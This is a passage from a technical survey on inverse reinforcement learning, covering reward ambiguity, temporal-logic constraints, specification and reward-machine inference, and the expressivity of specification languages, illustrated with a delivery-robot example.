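|---|---|
| The full policy of a demonstrator who sometimes takes worse actions | Shaping and redistribution |
| Unlimited recordings of that demonstrator | Shaping, redistribution, and any change in places that nobody can reach from the starting states |
| Every optimal action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
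| Unlimited recordings of an optimal demonstrator | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the visited states, which leaves the reward elsewhere almost free |

These are theorems about unlimited data, so a better algorithm or a longer recording session can't get round them.

### When the ambiguity does harm

Skalse and colleagues call ambiguity tolerable for a given purpose if every reward function consistent with the data leads to the same result. With most kinds of data, the ambiguity is tolerable for computing an optimal policy in the training environment. This condition is much harder to meet when the policy is for a new environment.

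Suppose the robot drives beside some gravel and slips onto it with probability 0.1. A redistribution could add 9 points for landing on gravel and subtract 1 for staying on the road without changing the expected reward, because 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. In the rain, the robot slips half the time, so the same redistribution adds an average of 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4 points, and the learned reward encourages the robot to drive beside the gravel. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities have changed, some redistribution can give an action any expected reward at all.

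Making the reward depend only on the state and action removes redistribution, but then shaping can do harm. The 3 points for entering gravel become a bonus for an action, such as driving east from cell 12. If the owner paves the next cell and moves the gravel elsewhere, the robot still gets 3 points for driving east and may never lose them later.

Ambiguity about the reward can be a problem even in the training environment. Most of the theory assumes that the demonstrator discounts exponentially, by powers of γ. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting, which fits human behaviour better. In their example, joining a gym has a reward of −1, exercising −16, and the later benefits +30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 on these three steps, the plan scores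 −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, so the person joins. Once they have joined, the weights on exercising and the benefits become 1 and 1/2, so exercising scores −16 + 15 = −1 and they go home. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL generally can't recover enough of the reward from demonstrators like this to identify the correct optimal policy. A formula has an advantage here, because whether a route satisfies it doesn't depend on how anyone discounts.

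### More demonstrations in different environments

More demonstrations can remove the ambiguity if they come from different conditions. Cao and colleagues consider two demonstrators who share a reward but have different discount factors or face different transition probabilities. If the conditions differ enough, only one reward fits both policies, up to an added constant that doesn't affect behaviour.

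Two settings differ enough if no shaping term in one is also a shaping term in the other, apart from constants. With 100 cells and 4 actions, a shared non-constant term would have to satisfy 400 equations with only 200 unknowns, which is unlikely if the actions have varied effects. Cao and colleagues warn, however, that the equations can be badly conditioned. If the settings are nearly alike, a small error in the estimated policies can become a large error in the reward.

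*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) turned this into a condition that a user can easily check. But the condition assumes complete knowledge of both policies, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it no longer guarantees transfer when the learner has only demonstrations. The later paper still proves that two experts are enough if their transition laws differ sufficiently.

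For the delivery robot, a few demonstrations on the new map could distinguish reward A from reward C, because a person with reward A would go round by road and a person with reward C would cross the gravel. But the owner would have to know that such a map was needed, and somebody would have to record the demonstrations on it. A formula is useful because it can replace some of these missing demonstrations.

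### What a formula rules out

The natural way to combine a specification with demonstrations is to start with the rewards that fit the demonstrations and discard those whose best policies violate the formula. On the training map, this rules out none of the candidates, because the best policy under A, B and C is the same 5-step road route, which satisfies ¬gravel U goal. On the new map, the best policies under B and C cross the gravel, so the learner discards B and C and keeps A. The learner therefore has to test candidates in situations that the demonstrations don't cover, which requires a model of those situations.

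The test cannot separate a reward from its shaped versions. By the shaping theorem, they all have the same optimal policies, so they all pass or all fail.

The specification also leaves open which of the routes that satisfy the formula are preferred. We could add a small penalty for left turns to reward A, or a bonus for passing the post office, and it would still be consistent with the specification.

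#### No penalty is large enough for every map

Discarding B and C might suggest that the robot could now keep reward A and forget the formula. A short calculation shows why this fails. Let w be the penalty per gravel cell, and suppose the direct route takes n steps and crosses 2 gravel cells, while the road route takes k extra steps:

- The gravel route scores 10 − n − 2w.
- The road route scores 10 − n − k.

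The road gives a higher total reward only if w is greater than k/2. On the new map k is 4, so any penalty above 2 is enough. Reward A has a penalty of 5, which works until the detour reaches 10 extra steps. For any finite penalty, the robot will cross the gravel on a map with a long enough detour. If no map has more than N cells, a penalty of N per gravel cell is always enough, but the designer has to know N, and the demonstrations may have suggested a much smaller number.

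*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, in a given environment and under mild conditions, a limit on expected cost has the same effect as subtracting a suitable multiple of the cost from the reward. The right multiple depends on the environment, just as k/2 depends on the map. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) similarly notes that a fixed penalty may not be enough in a new environment, whereas a constraint still holds there.

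### When the formula explains too much

The alternative is to keep the formula as a side constraint, so that the learner considers only policies that satisfy it. This can make the reward more ambiguous.

On the training map, maximum-entropy IRL could distinguish A from B only because the demonstrator had avoided a route across gravel. Once the formula forbids that route, only the demonstrated route is left, and its probability is 100% under every reward. The demonstrations no longer favour A over B, or even over a reward that gives 5 points for each gravel cell.

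The learned reward may therefore contain no gravel penalty, because the formula already explains why the demonstrator kept off the gravel. This does no harm as long as the planner must obey the formula. On the new map, A, B and C then all lead to the 8-step road route. But if someone copies only the reward into another robot, that robot may drive over the gravel.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a similar loss of information happens in general when a constraint on expected cost is active, meaning that the demonstrator is right at the limit. In their smallest example, one of two actions is worth 2 points more than the other. The demonstrator would choose the better action 88% of the time without a constraint, but the constraint caps this at 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint wrongly infers an advantage of 1.1 points. An observer who knows about it can conclude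 only that the advantage is at least 1.1 points, which is less precise but consistent with the true value.

They also prove that, for the kinds of regularised demonstrators they study, the learner can safely reuse the reward under all small changes to the transition probabilities and all settings of the limit, including no limit, only if it has recovered the reward up to a constant. This is rarely possible without restricting the set of rewards in advance. One restriction that works is a small set of features that cannot reproduce either shaping or the cost of the constraint. In the delivery example, this would mean leaving out the gravel feature. The learner might then recover the rest of the reward exactly, but the robot would always need the formula alongside it.

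Wen's bonus is therefore vulnerable to long detours, and Djeumou's constraint to reuse of the reward without the formula.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour don't include temporal formulas in their theorems, and extending the theorems to cover them would take further work. In a product MDP, the probability of breaking the gravel rule equals the expected number of moves into the state Failed, which looks like the kind of cost they study. But their costs are discounted, so a late violation would count for less than an early one.

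### Every stage needs its own evidence

The product MDP adds another kind of ambiguity. The delivery robot has 300 product states, so a reward can contain 1,200 numbers instead of 400. By the same count as before, the full policy determines 900 of them and leaves 300 free.

The demonstrations also have to cover more states. If every recording of the coffee task stops at the coffee machine, the learner has no evidence about how the demonstrator uses the same corridor afterwards, on the way to the office. The product is itself an MDP, so Skalse and colleagues' results apply directly, and the reward is almost unconstrained in states that an optimal demonstrator never visits.

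Neither the demonstrations nor the formula shows what the robot should do in the state Failed, after it has slipped onto gravel. Successful demonstrations never enter that state, and once the robot has violated the formula, all continuations are equally bad under it. A sensible owner would probably want the robot to leave the gravel and finish the delivery.

A learner can reduce the data it needs by using the same reward features at every stage. Evidence about how someone walks down the corridor before getting the coffee then also applies afterwards, but the learner can no longer represent someone who hurries on the way there and walks carefully on the way back. If nobody supplies the automaton, the learner must infer that too. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows that even ample information about the policy identifies a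 reward machine only up to an equivalence class.

### Training against many rewards at once

A learner can look for a policy that does reasonably well under all the rewards that fit, instead of choosing one of them. Zhou and Li (2023) take this approach in Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward (*PAGAR*). They begin with a task that a policy either accomplishes or fails, such as reaching a target with a probability above 90%. They call a reward aligned with the task if every policy that scores high enough under it is sure to succeed. Low enough scores may also guarantee failure, and scores in between guarantee nothing.

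Suppose the delivery robot succeeds if it has at least a 90% chance of obeying the formula. On the new map, the road scores 2 under reward A and the gravel route scores −4. A policy that crosses the gravel at least 10% of the time averages at most 1.4. Every policy that scores more than 1.4 therefore succeeds, so A is aligned. C is misaligned because its best policy always crosses the gravel.

*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) describes the later version of the method, which uses a stricter definition that requires every acceptable policy to outscore every unacceptable one. Reward A fails this test if a slow 15-step road trip is acceptable, because that trip scores −5 and the gravel route scores −4. A reward that includes any ordinary preference, such as saving time, can easily fail in the same way.

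PAGAR keeps every reward under which the demonstrations come within a chosen margin of the best possible score. It then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best score under the same reward. In practice, it repeats three steps:

1. It trains an antagonist policy to score as highly as possible under the current reward.
2. It trains the protagonist, which is the policy the user wants, under the same reward.
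3. It changes the reward to widen the gap between them, with a penalty if the demonstrations no longer score well enough.

Zhou and Li prove that the resulting policy is acceptable if, roughly, the set contains aligned rewards that clearly separate good policies from bad ones, and some policy has low regret under every reward in the set.

The delivery robot shows why the last condition matters. A and C fit the training demonstrations equally well, and their regrets on the new map are:

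| Route | Regret under A | Regret under C |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 14 |
| Gravel | 6 | 0 |

A policy that takes the gravel with probability p has a regret of 6p under A and 14(1 − p) under C. The larger of the two is smallest at p = 0.7, where both are 4.2. The cautious choice by this measure is to cross the gravel 70% of the time, because the wrong route has a larger regret under C than under A. Minimax regret counts all the candidates as possible and gives no extra weight to avoiding gravel. If the formula first removes C, the best policy takes the road every time.

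The experiments are encouraging, although none used a formal specification. Zhou and Li (2024) tested PAGAR in small mazes where the agent sees only the area in front of it. After 10 demonstrations in one maze, an agent trained with PAGAR learned to solve mazes with other layouts better than agents trained with GAIL or two other imitation methods. It could practise in the new mazes but had no demonstrations there. In simulated control tasks with fixed datasets, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score from 80.8 to 92.9 on one task, gave smaller gains on two others and made no difference on the fourth. Each average comes from four runs, and the existing method's score on the first task varied widely. The paper describes PAGAR as a way to circumvent reward ambiguity, not resolve it.

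### Measuring what the formula adds

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives a way to measure how harmful the remaining ambiguity is. It treats each piece of feedback, such as a demonstration or a comparison between two trajectories, as the set of rewards it allows, and combines feedback by intersecting these sets. The learner then chooses the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over the rewards that remain. That loss is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the intended use.

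In their illustration, a learner estimates how strongly a person called Alice prefers one driving policy to another. The true answer is 0.39, but six pieces of feedback are consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. The robust answer is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. An answer based on an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could be wrong by 1.64. The robust answer's actual error was 0.19, but a learner who doesn't know Alice's reward can rely only on the 0.82 bound.

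Lazzati and Metelli don't consider temporal formulas, but one could treat a formula as another piece of feedback that allows only rewards whose best policies satisfy it. If A and C are the only candidate rewards and the purpose is to plan on the new map, the uninformativeness is 4.2 without the formula and 0 with it. On the training map it is 0 either way, because the same route is best under both rewards.

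These figures come from an example with two hand-picked rewards. No published theorem appears to measure how much ambiguity temporal formulas remove in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's work on cost constraints comes closest, and it shows that a known constraint can leave more rewards that fit the demonstrations. Current research on sets of fitting rewards is mostly about other kinds of evidence, as in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), which combines several imperfect demonstrators. A theorem for formulas would have to specify the environments where the robot will use the reward, since the same formula can remove all the harmful ambiguity on one map and none on another.

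## Can the specification be inferred from the demonstrations?

The hybrid methods described so far need a person to supply the formula. That is realistic for a rule about gravel, but less so for laying a dinner table. People who lay one every week may never have put the rules into words, let alone LTL, but they could easily show a robot how they do it. Specification inference algorithms take demonstrations and return a formula or a task automaton.

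An inferred formula may also transfer to a new map better than an inferred reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give an example on a small grid where a robot has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on a few demonstrations and learned a reward that led to correct behaviour on that grid. When they removed one recharging tile, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. This is one case with one discount factor, but the learned reward had the same weakness as a finite gravel penalty. A formula that forbids lava would rule out the bad route on both grids.

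### Anything goes

Inferring the formula brings the ambiguity back one level up. Suppose a short trip by the delivery robot produces the sequence road, road, goal. To keep the counting simple, suppose also that each position is exactly one of road, gravel or goal, so there are 27 possible sequences of three. The demonstration satisfies all of these formulas:

| Formula | Meaning | Sequences it accepts |
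|---|---|---|
| true | Anything goes | 27 |
| F goal | Reach the goal | 19 |
| ¬gravel U goal | Keep off gravel until the goal | 13 |
| F goal ∧ G ¬gravel | Reach the goal and never touch gravel | 7 |
| road ∧ X road ∧ X X goal | Make exactly this trip | 1 |

Another successful demonstration can only eliminate formulas that are too strict. For example, the sequence road, goal, gravel would eliminate the last two rows. But no behaviour violates the formula "true", so it fits every set of demonstrations, however large.

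A learner that picks the shortest formula will therefore return "true". One that picks the tightest formula, meaning the one that accepts the fewest sequences, will return the formula in the last row and forbid every trip of a different length. Bayesian inference can balance shortness against tightness. If the demonstrator picks at random from the acceptable sequences, this trip has a probability of 1/27 under "true", 1/7 under "reach the goal and never touch gravel", and 1 under the last formula. A prior can then penalize long formulas.

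However, enough identical trips can outweigh the prior. Each one makes the last formula 7 times more probable relative to the one above it, so four trips multiply its odds by 2,401, which is enough to overcome a prior of 1,000 to 1 against it. A single trip of a different kind would have ruled out the last formula.

### Comparing the demonstrator with chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues measure tightness by how often a robot that chooses its actions at random would satisfy the formula. Let a be the fraction of the n demonstrations that satisfy a formula φ, and let b be the probability that random actions satisfy it. Their maximum-entropy model gives φ a score approximately proportional to its probability:

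score(φ) = exp(n × [a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))])

The score is 0 if a is less than b, because the model assumes that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from the rate expected by chance.

For "true", a and b are both 1, so the bracket is 0 and the score is 1. Suppose random actions satisfy some other formula 10% of the time. If all five demonstrations satisfy it, its score is 100,000. If one of the five breaks it, its score is still about 900, so a bad demonstration lowers a formula's score without ruling the formula out.

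This score doesn't penalize long formulas, so a formula that accepted only the demonstrated routes would beat all others. The method avoids this by considering only a limited list of candidates. In the experiment, a small grammar generated 930 of them.

If one formula implies another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter formula always scores at least as well. The search algorithm uses this by starting from "false", which accepts nothing, and working towards looser formulas. It computes b only when a formula fits more demonstrations than the stricter formulas just before it. Computing b takes the most computation, and the algorithm did it 172 times instead of 930. The whole search took about 95 seconds.

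The robot in this experiment already had the rule about recharging and lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it a second rule, that after stepping in water it must dry off on a brown tile before recharging. The algorithm returned exactly this rule, and a logical "and" was enough to combine it with the old one. Adding two learned rewards, by contrast, would have required someone to choose their relative scale. But the list of candidate rules already included the correct one, and the robot already had detectors for all four colours.

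### Templates and a belief over formulas

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, keep a probability distribution over formulas instead of choosing one. Every candidate joins three kinds of clause with "and":

- conditions that must always hold, such as G ¬collision
- subtasks that the robot must eventually complete, such as F fork-placed
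- orderings, such as ¬bowl-placed U plate-placed.

A person supplies the propositions, the labelling function, and lists of possible conditions and subtasks. The learner has to work out which clauses belong in the formula.

The prior includes each possible condition and subtask with probability 0.8. It draws the orderings from one of three random processes, which produce a single sequence of all the subtasks, several separate chains, or trees in which one subtask can come before several others.

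The likelihood favours strict formulas. A formula with m clauses has 2^m possible combinations of true and false clauses, and only one satisfies the formula. Shah and colleagues treat these combinations as equally likely, so each extra clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. For ten such demonstrations, an extra clause multiplies the likelihood by 1,024. A demonstration that breaks the formula greatly reduces the formula's likelihood, but not to zero.

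They also tried a likelihood that treats all satisfied formulas equally. In a simulated navigation task, it gave more probability to simple, uninformative formulas and was worse at recovering the complete specification. So the "anything goes" problem occurs in practice, and rewarding strictness helps.

#### Laying the table

For a more realistic test, six people gave 71 demonstrations of laying a table, while a motion-capture system tracked eight pieces of tableware and the demonstrators' wrists. The actual rules were to keep both wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece that the meal required, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. With the prior based on separate chains, the correct formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set. The most probable formula with the prior based on trees, after all 71 demonstrations, also required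 the fork before the spoon.

Only four of the 71 demonstrations broke that order. The order was a habit, but successful demonstrations alone are not enough to tell a strong habit from a rule. A reader who understood the extra clause in the formula could delete it. If it stayed, a robot holding a spoon might wait indefinitely for a clean fork.

Examples of failure don't always solve this problem. Shah and colleagues also used 24 simulated air-combat exercises in which an expert had judged whether each objective was met. One objective was to lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft. The inferred formula included that condition, but it also required friendly forces to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters, because this often happened in successful exercises. The method still predicted the expert's verdicts on this objective better than recurrent neural networks did, with an F1 score of 0.88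 compared with 0.48. This comparison is weak because the networks had very little data and usually predicted the most common outcome.

#### Planning with the belief

A distribution over formulas lets the robot hedge. Suppose the delivery robot's belief is:

| Formula | Probability |
|---|---|
| Keep off gravel until the goal | 50% |
| Reach the goal and never touch gravel | 30% |
| Reach the goal, never touch gravel, and visit the post office | 20% |

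A planner that uses only the most probable formula may park on gravel after the delivery. A planner that maximises the total probability of the formulas it satisfies will keep off gravel throughout and also visit the post office, however far away it is. A compromise is to take the shortest route that satisfies formulas with a total probability of at least 80%. That route avoids gravel but skips the post office.

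Roboticists call this planning with uncertain specifications. The planner has to track progress through every formula it considers, so the product MDP can grow very quickly. If two formulas conflict, someone also has to decide whether the robot should follow the more probable one or avoid the worse mistake. Planning over several formulas doesn't help if the correct formula doesn't fit any of the templates.

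### Detours as evidence

People usually avoid unnecessary effort, so their behavior provides evidence about what they consider forbidden. *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) assumes that the demonstrator satisfies a formula while nearly minimizing a quantity such as path length.

Suppose someone takes the 8-step road route on the delivery robot's new map, although a 4-step route crosses gravel. The detour would be pointless if the only requirement were to reach the goal, so the learner can reject "reach the goal" as the full specification and treat the shortcut as an example of forbidden behaviour. This avoids asking a person to demonstrate failures, such as spilling a drink or hitting an obstacle, which Chou and colleagues point out can be unsafe.

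Since people are not perfectly efficient, the user sets a tolerance δ, and the method assumes that a demonstration takes at most 1 + δ times the minimum number of steps needed to satisfy the formula. With δ = 0.5, the 8-step demonstration implies that any route shorter than 8/1.5 ≈ 5.3 steps must break the formula, so the 4-step shortcut is evidence that the formula forbids gravel. With δ = 1, the limit drops to 4 steps, and the learner can no longer infer anything from the shortcut.

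The algorithm works as follows:

1. It looks for a formula of a given size that all the demonstrations satisfy and all the forbidden examples violate.
2. A planner searches for a trajectory that satisfies this formula at a cost below the limit.
3. If the planner finds one, the algorithm adds it to the forbidden examples and returns to step 1. If there is none, the algorithm returns the formula.
4. If no formula of the current size fits, the algorithm allows a larger one.

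Chou and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the shortest consistent formula if one exists in their language and the planner never misses a trajectory with a lower objective value. For complicated robots, they use a faster planner that can miss such trajectories.

The method can also learn where a proposition is true. A person specifies the number of propositions and the shape of their regions, such as boxes. The algorithm then uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which any locally optimal path must meet, to locate the regions' edges. For example, an otherwise unnecessary bend in the path suggests that the path is following an edge.

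#### A mug, a coffee machine and a robot arm

In one simulation, a robot had to collect a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to its goal, while avoiding obstacles. From a single demonstration, the algorithm learned that the mug came before the coffee, but not that the coffee came before the goal, because in that building the missing requirement added nothing to the cost. A demonstration in another building, where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine before going to the goal, was enough to recover the full formula. Varied environments therefore help identify formulas, as they help identify rewards.

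The most demanding test of formula learning used a model of a Kuka arm with seven joints. The arm had to press a button on a tap to fill a cup, grasp the cup and take it to a customer, keeping it level once grasped. Chou and colleagues recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality and set δ to 0.7. They gave the algorithm approximate regions for the objects and two irrelevant propositions, one for a different cup and one for a handover area.

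The first candidate formula allowed the arm to grasp the cup before pressing the button, and it required a level cup only after the arm had reached the customer. The planner exploited both gaps to find lower-cost motions. The second candidate fixed the levelness requirement, and the third was correct. Each round took about 30 minutes. The final formula didn't include the handover area, although both demonstrations passed through it, because passing through it added no cost.

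This is an advantage over rewarding strictness, which can turn a harmless habit into a rule. But the method can't learn a genuine requirement if obeying it adds no cost in any of the demonstrations. It also needs the right kind of cost function. If the demonstrator merely dislikes gravel, as under reward A, but the learner's cost function counts only steps, the learner may infer from the detour that gravel is strictly forbidden.

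Chou and colleagues' method can learn the weights in a cost function, but a person still has to choose its terms. In a simulated quadrotor task, four demonstrations were enough to recover the formula, the regions and the weights together. With only one demonstration, the algorithm confused the building the quadrotor had to avoid with one of the places it had to visit.

### Asking the demonstrator to try things

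In *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the learner chooses which sequences the demonstrator should try. It infers an automaton with L\*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, and then learns a reward on the product MDP.

L\* begins with membership queries, each of which tests whether a sequence of subgoals completes the task. In the coffee task, the answer is no for "office" and yes for "coffee, office". The automaton therefore needs different states for the empty history and the history "coffee", because adding "office" completes the task only in the second case. L\* puts two histories in the same state if every continuation it has tried gives the same answer for both.

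Once the answers determine a complete automaton, L\* makes a conjecture query to check whether the automaton is correct. If it isn't, L\* needs a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton classifies wrongly. L\* then uses the counterexample to make further membership queries and build a better automaton.

The 2020 method answers these queries through behaviour:

1. For each membership query, the demonstrator tries to carry out the sequence, and the environment reports success or failure. A sequence that the demonstrator can't carry out counts as a failure.
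2. If the sequence succeeds, the demonstrator records several demonstrations of it.
3. The learner builds the product MDP from the automaton and uses maximum-entropy IRL to train a reward network with the same kinds of input as Wen's.
4. The learner simulates the resulting policy and measures how often it completes the task. If the success rate is too low, the learner searches the simulated runs for a counterexample and gives it to L\*.

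Strictly speaking, step 4 tests the policy, not the automaton. A wrong automaton can pass if the policy rarely goes where the mistake matters.

#### Results on unseen maps

The experiments used a simulated aircraft flying over a grid of buildings, trees, barrels, stones and other objects. A region was any 3-by-3 block of cells, and its type depended on which object filled more than six of them. The hardest of the three tasks was to visit regions of types 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and visiting them in any other order meant permanent failure.

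At an intermediate stage of this task, the automaton accepted the correct sequence but also accepted one that began 0, 2 and then restarted from 0. It did not yet capture that a mistake was irreversible. The algorithm corrected this error and, in all three tasks, recovered an automaton equivalent to the real one after at most three rounds.

The researchers compared the method with two versions of deep maximum-entropy IRL. One had no memory, and the other had four memory bits that recorded which types of region the aircraft had visited. All the learners trained on one map. These are their average success rates on ten randomly generated maps that they had not seen:

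| Task | Inferred automaton | Four memory bits | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Task 3, with a repeated region | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

The paper reports an advantage of "at least nine times" on complicated tasks. The averages on the unseen maps for task 3 give a ratio of 8.7, which roughly agrees. The paper attributes the failure of the memory bits to the repeated region. The bit for type 0 is already on when the aircraft has to return to that region, so the second visit doesn't change the memory.

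This is good evidence that the right memory structure transfers to new maps of the same kind. It is weaker evidence for learning an automaton in general, because four simple bits did almost as well on task 1 and also reached 0.89 on task 2. Inferring an automaton is worth the extra effort when order and repetition matter.

Answering these queries could be difficult outside a simulator, because the demonstrator has to act them out, including those that fail, and the environment has to provide a reliable signal of whether each attempt succeeded. For the delivery robot, one query might be to drive over gravel and then to the goal. If this would wreck the wheels, the owner will want to answer the query without driving the robot over gravel.

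### How much behaviour identifies a reward machine?

Researchers have more recently studied how much can be learned from the demonstrator's choices alone, without success signals. Shehab and colleagues (2025) use the fact that if someone behaves differently in the same place after two histories, as in the corridor of the coffee task, those histories must have led to different states of the reward machine. Each such pair of histories gives a constraint. A logical constraint solver then finds the smallest machine that separates every pair, and IRL infers the rewards.

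This requires the probability of each action in each state after every possible sequence of propositions, up to some length. Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of |S| × u² is always enough, where |S| is the number of states in the MDP and u is an upper bound on the number of states in the machine. For a patrol task on a grid of 16 cells with a four-state machine, this length is 16 × 4² = 256, but in practice sequences of length 6 were enough to recover the machine, apart from the names of its states. Adding a hallway between the rooms raised the length needed to 9.

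Some distinctions in a specification cannot be inferred from demonstrations, however long they are. In one example, a robot had to stack blocks in configuration a and then in configuration b, without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Once it had succeeded or failed, nothing it did affected its future reward, so it acted at random in both cases. More than 1,000 machines with up to four states fitted this behaviour. The real machine had four states, but with a limit of three, the method found one that fitted equally well. The preference for simplicity therefore produced a definite answer that did not match the original task.

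The published version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025), adds tests on a robot arm with continuous states and on data from experiments with mice.

#### Learning the propositions as well

The same researchers, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, removed the need for a labelling function in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), which uses histories of grid cells instead of propositions. The constraint solver must find both a machine and an assignment of cells to propositions that explain the demonstrator's choices. The same length, |S| × u², is sufficient in theory.

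In a warehouse example, the robot had to travel back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. From histories of up to 9 steps, the method recovered the machine and correctly grouped the cells into pickup, drop-off, danger and everything else. All 12 solutions were the same apart from the names.

The number of histories grows exponentially with their length. In the patrol task, 9 steps produced 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different machine states, and these took up about 25 GB. An active version of the method selects pairs on which the remaining candidate machines are evenly divided, then checks how the demonstrator would behave after each history. This version used about 0.15 GB and half the running time. In 96.6% of trials it narrowed the candidates to the correct machine by length 13, whereas random queries left an average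 of 378 candidates.

These checks are easy in a simulation that already contains the demonstrator's policy. With a real person, each check would require recreating a particular history and watching what the person does next, probably many times. Shehab and colleagues describe their work as a foundation, not a complete practical system.

### Where the propositions come from

All these methods need something besides successful demonstrations to rule out "anything goes", and nearly all of them need a person to supply the propositions:

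| Method | Propositions | Other main inputs | Evidence against loose formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues | Supplied | Model of the world, list of candidate formulas | Random actions would satisfy them too often |
| Shah and colleagues | Supplied | Templates and priors | Strict formulas get a higher likelihood |
| Chou and colleagues | Number and shape supplied, exact regions learned | Model of the robot, form of the cost, δ | The demonstrator passed up cheaper trajectories |
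| *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Supplied | Model of the world, success signal | Some sequences fail |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2025 | Supplied | Model of the world, action probabilities, limit on machine size | Actions in the same place depend on the history |
| Shehab and colleagues, 2026 | Learned | As in 2025, but for histories of states | As in 2025 |

The propositions supplied to the learner already contain much of the specification. If the delivery robot has a gravel detector, someone has already guessed that gravel might matter, and the learner only has to find out how. Without one, a learner restricted to the supplied propositions cannot return a rule about gravel. Other recent methods allow for noisy labels, but according to Shehab and colleagues they still assume that a noisy labelling function exists.

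The 2026 method learns the propositions from behaviour, but its learned labelling function is a table that assigns each cell of one grid to a numbered group. The table doesn't show that the cells in group 3 are gravel, so it can't identify gravel on a new map. A detector based on the cells' appearance could identify it, and Shehab and colleagues suggest learning one with the help of pre-trained models.

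## What can temporal logic and automata not express?

A specification, whether inferred by an algorithm or written by hand, can only express what its language allows. Specification languages differ in how much of the past they can track and in whether they can rank outcomes by degree or only accept or reject them.

### Four tasks that separate the languages

Suppose the delivery robot carries soup, and its state records only where it is and whether it is spilling. Four tasks are enough to distinguish the main languages. All except the kitchen task have episodes of limited length.

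| Task | Reward on states | LTL | Finite automaton | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A, then B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross a pressure plate an even number of times | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep returning to the kitchen forever | No | Yes | No | No |
| Spill as little as possible | Yes | No | No | Yes |

"Visit A, then B" needs a memory of whether the robot has been to A, just as the coffee task did.

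The pressure plate opens a gate at the first crossing and closes it at the next, so the gate is closed after an even number of crossings. A finite automaton can track this with two states, Even and Odd, switching between them at each crossing. LTL cannot express whether the number of crossings is even. If the robot drives back and forth over the plate, then for any LTL formula there is a number of crossings beyond which one more never changes the formula's truth value, even though each crossing opens or closes the gate. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) notes that automata that read infinite sequences can express everything in LTL and more.

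LTL can express the kitchen task as G F kitchen, but an ordinary finite automaton cannot, because it accepts or rejects finite sequences and no finite sequence shows whether the task is satisfied. A reward machine with discounted rewards also fails, because the discounted total changes continuously with the policy, while the probability of satisfying the formula can jump. For example, suppose one policy sets off for the kitchen with a probability of one in a million at each step, and another never sets off. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, yet their discounted rewards are almost the same.

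Suppose three routes for the soup always spill 0, 1 and 10 drops. A formula is either true or false for each route, so at least two must tie. "Never spill" separates the first route from the others, and "spill at most five drops" separates the last, but no single formula ranks all three, whereas a reward of −1 per drop does.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, pair by pair. It defines a task as a ranking of all policies, and assumes a finite environment and policies that ignore the past. Under these assumptions, LTL and reward machines can each express a task that the other cannot. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes reward machines as less expressive than LTL because they cannot handle infinite sequences.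 They do have that limitation, but the soup and pressure plate examples show that it doesn't make them less expressive than LTL. Some of the 17 formalisms can express everything that LTL and reward machines can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these is practical to optimise in general.

### What a reward on states can rank

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered tasks stated as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each type, they proved that some environments have tasks that no reward function can express if it depends only on the current step. They assumed a finite environment, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor.

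One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". Suppose the robot passes two junctions, and may turn left at both or right at both but must not mix. If both of these policies are optimal, then left and right are both optimal at each junction, so turning left and then right is optimal too. No reward on the junctions can exclude the mixed routes. In LTL the task is simple:

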